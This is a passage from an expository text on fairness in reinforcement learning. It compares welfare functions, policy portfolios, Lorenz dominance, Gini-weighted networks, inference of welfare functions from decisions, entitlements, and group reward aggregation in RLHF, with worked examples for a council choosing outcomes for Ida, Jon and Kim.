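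The working version of QFair also departs from the formula by rescaling the critic's scores so that their spread across actions is the same in every state. With two actions, the scores become +1 and −1 unless they are equal. If π goes south 10% of the time and the critic scores south higher, giving the scores a weight of 1 raises this to 45%, whether going south would help Jon a lot or very little.

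In the simulation of sea otters and abalone, the adjusted policies had the most equal populations and the highest minimum of all the methods, including the three Gini algorithms from the previous section, and their total was competitive. Results were weaker with more components. The table shows results with PPO, the standard algorithm, for four crops that regrow at different rates (5 random seeds) and for three resources in a maze (10 seeds).

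| Policy | Crops: total | Crops: lowest | Maze: total | Maze: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| The same, adjusted by QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.22 |
| GGF-PPO, trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 280 | 57 |

QFair raised the total in both cases, so PPO had not found the policy with the highest total. But QFair barely improved the worst-served component. Training on Gini welfare from the start improved it far more, but lowered the total by about 3% in the maze and 31% with the crops. This improvement depended on the algorithm, since GGF-A2C left the lowest crop at zero.

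The way the critic learns may explain QFair's weakness here. The critic estimates what will happen if the agent takes one action and then roughly follows the old policy. If the neglected crop is ten steps away and the old policy never goes there, the critic estimates no benefit from a single step towards it, and so doesn't favour that step.

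## Choosing a welfare function when people disagree

The algorithms in the previous sections require a welfare function, but the people who choose it may disagree. Suppose a council must choose among the outcomes A = (1, 9, 20), B = (4, 8, 12) and C = (5, 5, 5) for Ida, Jon and Kim. A member who cares about the average picks A, one who favours Nash welfare picks B, and one who favours maximin picks C. More training can't settle their disagreement, but a designer can offer the council several policies, infer a function from its past decisions, or build an agent that accepts whatever function the council sets later.

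### A few policies for every power mean

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) proposes giving decision-makers a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every power mean from maximin to the average. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every exponent p up to 1, its best policy reaches at least a share α of the highest possible welfare. The table shows these shares for the council's three options.

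| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0 (Nash) | 78% | 100% | 69% |
| −∞ (maximin) | 20% | 80% | 100% |

B achieves at least 80% of the optimal welfare for every p, so B alone is a 0.8-approximate portfolio. Any higher target requires all three options, because only A exceeds 80% for the average, only C exceeds it for maximin, and neither A nor C exceeds it for Nash welfare.

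The algorithm starts from a low value of p,

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α),

where N is the number of people. At p₀, the power mean of any outcome is at most 1/α times its smallest component. The best policy for p₀ is therefore good enough for every lower p too, including maximin. The algorithm then searches upwards for a higher p at which this policy still reaches the share α, finds the best policy there, and repeats until it reaches p = 1. With a 90% target and an exact search, it would start with C at p = −10.4, switch to B at about −2.8 and to A at about 0.64.

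The search doesn't have to check every p in an interval, because a power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's welfare at the lower end is at least α times the best welfare at the upper end, then its welfare is at least α times the best achievable at every p in between.

The number of policies is at most of order ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. This is because the algorithm adds another policy only after the best attainable welfare has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α, and over the whole range it can rise by at most a factor of κ. For κ = 100 and a 90% target, this allows at most 88 policies, however many people there are. The guarantee covers both expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns, but it assumes that everyone gets a positive reward at every step, so it doesn't apply to a taxi task in which only deliveries earn a reward.

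In the experiments, far fewer policies were enough. For each portfolio, the table gives the lowest share of the best welfare that it reached across the range of p.

| Task | One policy | Larger portfolio | Same size, random values of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods | 0.706 | 0.998 (4 policies) | 0.888 |
| Health calls to mothers in India | 0.924 | 0.982 (2 policies) | 0.941 |
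| Taxi with 4 routes | 0.66 | 0.97 (3 policies) | 0.65 |

The health task uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends weekly voice messages to mothers and has health workers call a limited number of them. A single policy came within 8% of the best welfare for every p, so the choice of p has little effect on the welfare score. The choice may still matter to the mothers, because the policies in a three-policy portfolio served age and education groups differently.

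Kim and colleagues measured these shares against a finite set of policies they had already trained, so a better policy outside that set would lower them. The method can also require many optimisations, such as the 69 it took to build the seven-policy portfolio for the health task. To reduce computation, another version fixes the number in advance and tries the midpoint of whichever interval of p seems worst covered. It reached 0.990 with seven optimisations in the health task, but only 0.921 with five in the disaster task, where the full method reached 1.000 with 62.

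The council still has to choose, but it can now compare what Ida, Jon and Kim would get instead of debating the value of an exponent.

### What the council can discard without agreeing

A portfolio over power means leaves out Gini welfare. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) compare outcomes in a way that covers both families. They use each outcome's *Lorenz vector*, which lists the running totals introduced earlier, counted from the poorest person up. One outcome *Lorenz-dominates* another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

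For example, (8, 0) has the Lorenz vector (0, 8) and (5, 3) has (3, 8), so (5, 3) dominates. A welfare function that is anonymous, concave and never falls when someone gains therefore cannot rank (8, 0) higher. Council members who agree to use a function of this kind can discard (8, 0) before they choose which one.

The outcome (3, 4) has the Lorenz vector (3, 7) and (8, 0) has (0, 8), so neither dominates the other. Michailidis and colleagues call it a limitation that Lorenz dominance can keep an outcome as unequal as (8, 0). But (8, 0) has the higher total, so discarding it would overrule anyone who wants to maximise the sum.

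Lorenz dominance can greatly shorten the list of options. In an example from Perny and co-authors, a series of N choices produces 2ᴺ Pareto-optimal value vectors of the form (x, 2ᴺ − 1 − x). Ten choices produce 1,024 vectors, each summing to 1,023, and only (511, 512) and (512, 511) remain after the Lorenz comparison. In other problems, the number of vectors that remain can still grow exponentially.

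A parameter λ between 0 and 1 makes the comparison less strict. It replaces the Lorenz vector with

λ × (the sorted values) + (1 − λ) × (the Lorenz vector).

For (5, 4) this gives 4 and 9 − 4λ, and for (8, 0) it gives 0 and 8. So (5, 4) dominates if λ is at most 0.25, and both options stay on the list if λ is higher. Even at λ = 1, the comparison can discard options that Pareto dominance would keep, because it ignores who gets which value. For example, it discards (1, 3) in favour of (4, 2), although the second person prefers (1, 3).

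Michailidis and colleagues learn the surviving policies with one network that takes in the state, the number of steps left and a desired return vector. The network learns to imitate stored runs. Training keeps the runs closest to the Lorenz-undominated ones, then sets the desired return slightly higher. They tested the method on planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with up to ten groups defined by local house prices. Each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line satisfied. They report better results than common multi-objective methods, particularly with many groups.

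One version of the algorithm takes the stored run with the highest total, splits that total equally to set a target, and gives priority to keeping runs that are close to this target. If the run is (8, 0), the target is (4, 4). This makes a further choice for the council, because it favours equal outcomes even where Lorenz dominance does not determine the ranking.

### One network for many Gini weights

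In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) also train a single network for many policies, but the network's extra input is a set of Gini weights. During training, the algorithm samples weights at random and chooses actions by the corresponding Gini score. Afterwards, a user can enter new weights and get a policy without retraining.

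They argue that the search can stay within the *convex coverage set*, the policies that are best for some weighted sum with fixed weights. This is true only if policies may randomise. In the earlier example with policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the best choice under Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3 is (4, 4) if the agent can't randomise, but (4, 4) isn't best for any weighted sum. If the agent can randomise, a coin toss between the other two policies is worth (5, 5) and scores higher. The coin toss is in the coverage set because it ties with those two policies for the best weighted sum when the weights are equal. An algorithm that keeps only one deterministic policy for each set of weights will miss it.

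The basic algorithm is deterministic, one extension adds accrued rewards to the state, and another also randomises. Siddique and colleagues tested these methods in simulations of sea otters and abalone, of resource gathering, and of advertising for seven products. They report higher Gini welfare scores for their methods than for three existing multi-policy algorithms, but the comparison favours their methods because the existing algorithms did not optimise Gini welfare.

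They also tested the otter and abalone policies on weights that they describe as unseen in training, (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and their methods gave more balanced populations than a network trained on weighted sums. But Gini welfare always puts the larger weight on the lower value, so the first and last weights define the same function, and the middle one is the plain average. The test therefore covers only two welfare functions. For the same reason, users of such a network can set how much priority the worse-off species gets, but they cannot choose to favor otters over abalone.

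### Inferring the function from past decisions

Officials who can't name their welfare function may still have made many decisions that reflect one. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give the example of public health officials who closed schools and restaurants during the COVID-19 pandemic. They assume that the official maximises a weighted power mean,

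M(u) = ( w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ )^(1/p),

where u lists how d people fare and the weights add up to 1. The task is to recover p, and sometimes the weights, from a record of choices between pairs of options.

Suppose an official gives everyone equal weight and chooses B over both A and C. B beats A if p is below about 0.41 and beats C if p is above about −4.7, so the two choices fit Nash welfare (p = 0), the harmonic mean (p = −1) and p = −4 equally well. Narrowing the range requires choices between options whose ranking changes at some value of p within it.

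If the weights are unknown, favouritism can look like concern for the worst-off. An official who maximises a weighted sum also chooses B over A if Ida's weight is above 0.6 and the others share the rest equally. Swapping Ida's and Kim's values in both options distinguishes the two explanations. The choice is then between (20, 9, 1) and (12, 8, 4), and an official with strong concern for the worst-off picks the second, while one who favours Ida picks the first. If p is minus infinity, the weights don't affect any choice, so nobody can infer them from a record of choices.

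Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows as log d if the weights are known, so going from a thousand people to a million only doubles it. With unknown weights, it grows as d log d. If each recorded choice has a 25% chance of being wrong, the bound quadruples. These results guarantee accurate predictions of similar future choices, which is weaker than finding the true p. For example, if the record only compares B with A and B with C, any p between −4.7 and 0.41 can predict every choice correctly.

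The method also assumes that the utilities are known, which affects how p can be interpreted. Suppose each person's wellbeing is the square root of the number of parcels she receives. An official who maximises total wellbeing then ranks parcel deliveries in the same order as the power mean of parcel counts with p = 1/2. An analyst who treats parcel counts as utilities would conclude that the official gives priority to the worse-off, although the official is a utilitarian who knows that each extra parcel brings less benefit.

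Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation charity, including donors, volunteers and staff. They chose p and the weights themselves, simulated noisy decisions and checked whether the algorithm could recover those values. Because the decisions were simulated, the tests do not reveal any real official's welfare function. With enough data, the algorithm's predictions came close to those of the true function, but its estimates of p varied more when the true value was negative. The researchers suggest that changes in p affect the fit less in that range.

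Even a perfect estimate would describe the decisions an official made, including any bias in them. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using the method both to understand such biases and to imitate successful decision-makers, but imitation requires a separate judgement that the decisions were good.

### An agent that accepts a new function

Cousins and colleagues argue that algorithm designers should not dictate what fairness means, and prefer to optimise a welfare function that society, government and the affected groups have agreed on. Because that agreement may change, the adversary in their learning model can replace the function at every step.

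The E4 algorithm can handle a change of welfare function because it explores without using one and needs it only to compute the policies it outputs. If the council replaces maximin with a Gini function, the agent has to plan again but needs no new experience. An agent trained by policy gradient on maximin, by contrast, may have collected little data on the policies that score well under the new function.

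However, E4's guarantee doesn't apply if the council chooses Nash welfare, the compromise between its two extreme members, because Nash welfare is too sensitive to errors near zero. For neural networks, Siddique and colleagues' run-time adjustment serves a similar purpose without retraining the original policy.

### When some people are entitled to more

The council may also disagree about whether the beneficiaries have equal claims. In *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) consider data centres and networks whose customers pay for different levels of service, and want to favour the higher tier while treating customers within a tier fairly.

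Their function gives each person an entitlement, and the entitlements add up to 1. It works as if more entitled people appeared several times in the population. Suppose Kim's entitlement is 4/6 and Ida and Jon have 1/6 each. The function then behaves as though there were six people, four of them copies of Kim. With Gini weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three people, each weight is split in half to give the six weights

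1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 1/12, 1/12.

Under A, Ida and Jon are the worst off and get 1/4 each, and Kim's four copies get the remaining 1/2. The score is 0.25 + 2.25 + 10 = 12.5.

| Entitlements of Ida, Jon and Kim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.83 | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 4/6 | 12.50 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.25 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Transfers between equally entitled people still follow the Pigou-Dalton principle. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the first person has the larger entitlement, and changing (10, 5, 15) to (10, 12, 8) raises the score from 9.17 to 9.67. Their text misprints two of the intermediate weights, but these scores follow from the definition. The principle can fail between unequally entitled people. If Kim has the larger entitlement, moving one unit from her to Ida in outcome A lowers the score from 12.5 to 12.25, even though Ida has 1 and Kim has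 20.

The formula works the same way whether Kim's entitlement reflects a higher fee, a greater medical need or a friend on the council. Yu and colleagues take the entitlements and the Gini weights as given, so someone else has to justify them.

### Groups who disagree about a chatbot's answers

Developers of language models face a version of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. If groups disagree, a single reward model can fail to reflect the preferences of smaller groups. A developer can instead fit one reward model per group, which gives each answer a reward vector, and combine the groups' expected rewards with a welfare function.

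Kim and colleagues mention examples of this approach. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and co-authors, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Zhong and co-authors use Nash welfare, and Park and co-authors use alpha-fairness. According to Kim and colleagues, such work typically fixes one welfare function and trains a single policy, so it does not settle which function the groups should accept.

Comparing reward levels between groups is difficult because of how developers fit the rewards. In the usual model, the probability that a group chooses answer x over answer y is

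1 / (1 + exp( −(r(x) − r(y)) )),

which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose group 1 chooses x 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1, and group 2 chooses y 88% of the time, a difference of 2. The table shows three sets of rewards that fit these choices equally well.

| Rewards of groups 1 and 2 | Answer x | Answer y | Maximin selects | Sum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
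| Lowest reward set to 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | tie | y |
| Group 2 plus 3 | (1, 3) | (0, 5) | x | y |
| Group 1 plus 3 | (4, 0) | (3, 2) | y | y |

We can't tell from the comparisons which of these rows is right, but the choices made by maximin and Nash welfare depend on it. Nash welfare, for example, selects x in the second row and y in the third. If units are comparable between groups but levels are not, requiring equal treatment of the groups leaves the sum as the only usable welfare function, as noted earlier.

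The units are also doubtful, because the fitted difference in reward measures how consistently a group chooses rather than how much it cares. If 88% of one group slightly prefer y and 73% of another would be seriously harmed by it, the fitted difference is still twice as large for the first group, as if that group had twice as much at stake.

A developer could fix the zero point by setting every group's reward to zero for the same reference answer, such as the one the model gave before this training, but this treats all groups as equally well served by the old model. If the old model already suited group 1 much better, maximin would not account for that advantage. To detect such an advantage, the developer needs evidence other than comparisons, such as how often the answers help people in each group solve their problem.

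### Ethics in a parameter

Critics may object that a welfare function turns an ethical decision into a technical setting. An engineer can write p = 0 or copy Gini weights from an earlier experiment, and the people affected may never learn that anyone made a choice. The setting can matter a lot. In the example of the van that starts in Ida's district, raising the Gini weight on the worse-off person from 0.52 to 0.53 gives Jon the same service as Ida instead of none.

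Using a plain sum involves the same decision but leaves it unstated. Adding up the parcels amounts to setting p = 1, which leaves Jon with nothing in this example. Making p explicit in the code at least lets other people question the choice, try different values and see who gains and who loses.

This reply is right that there is no neutral default, but it doesn't justify any particular value of p or give the engineer the authority to choose one. To authorize a choice, the council would need to see its consequences in terms it understands, and a short list of outcomes is more useful for this than a value of p. The council would also need a say in how the rewards are measured, because an engineer can change which option is chosen without changing the welfare function. Adding 10 to Ida's rewards moves the choice under Nash welfare from B to A, just as raising p to 1/2 does.
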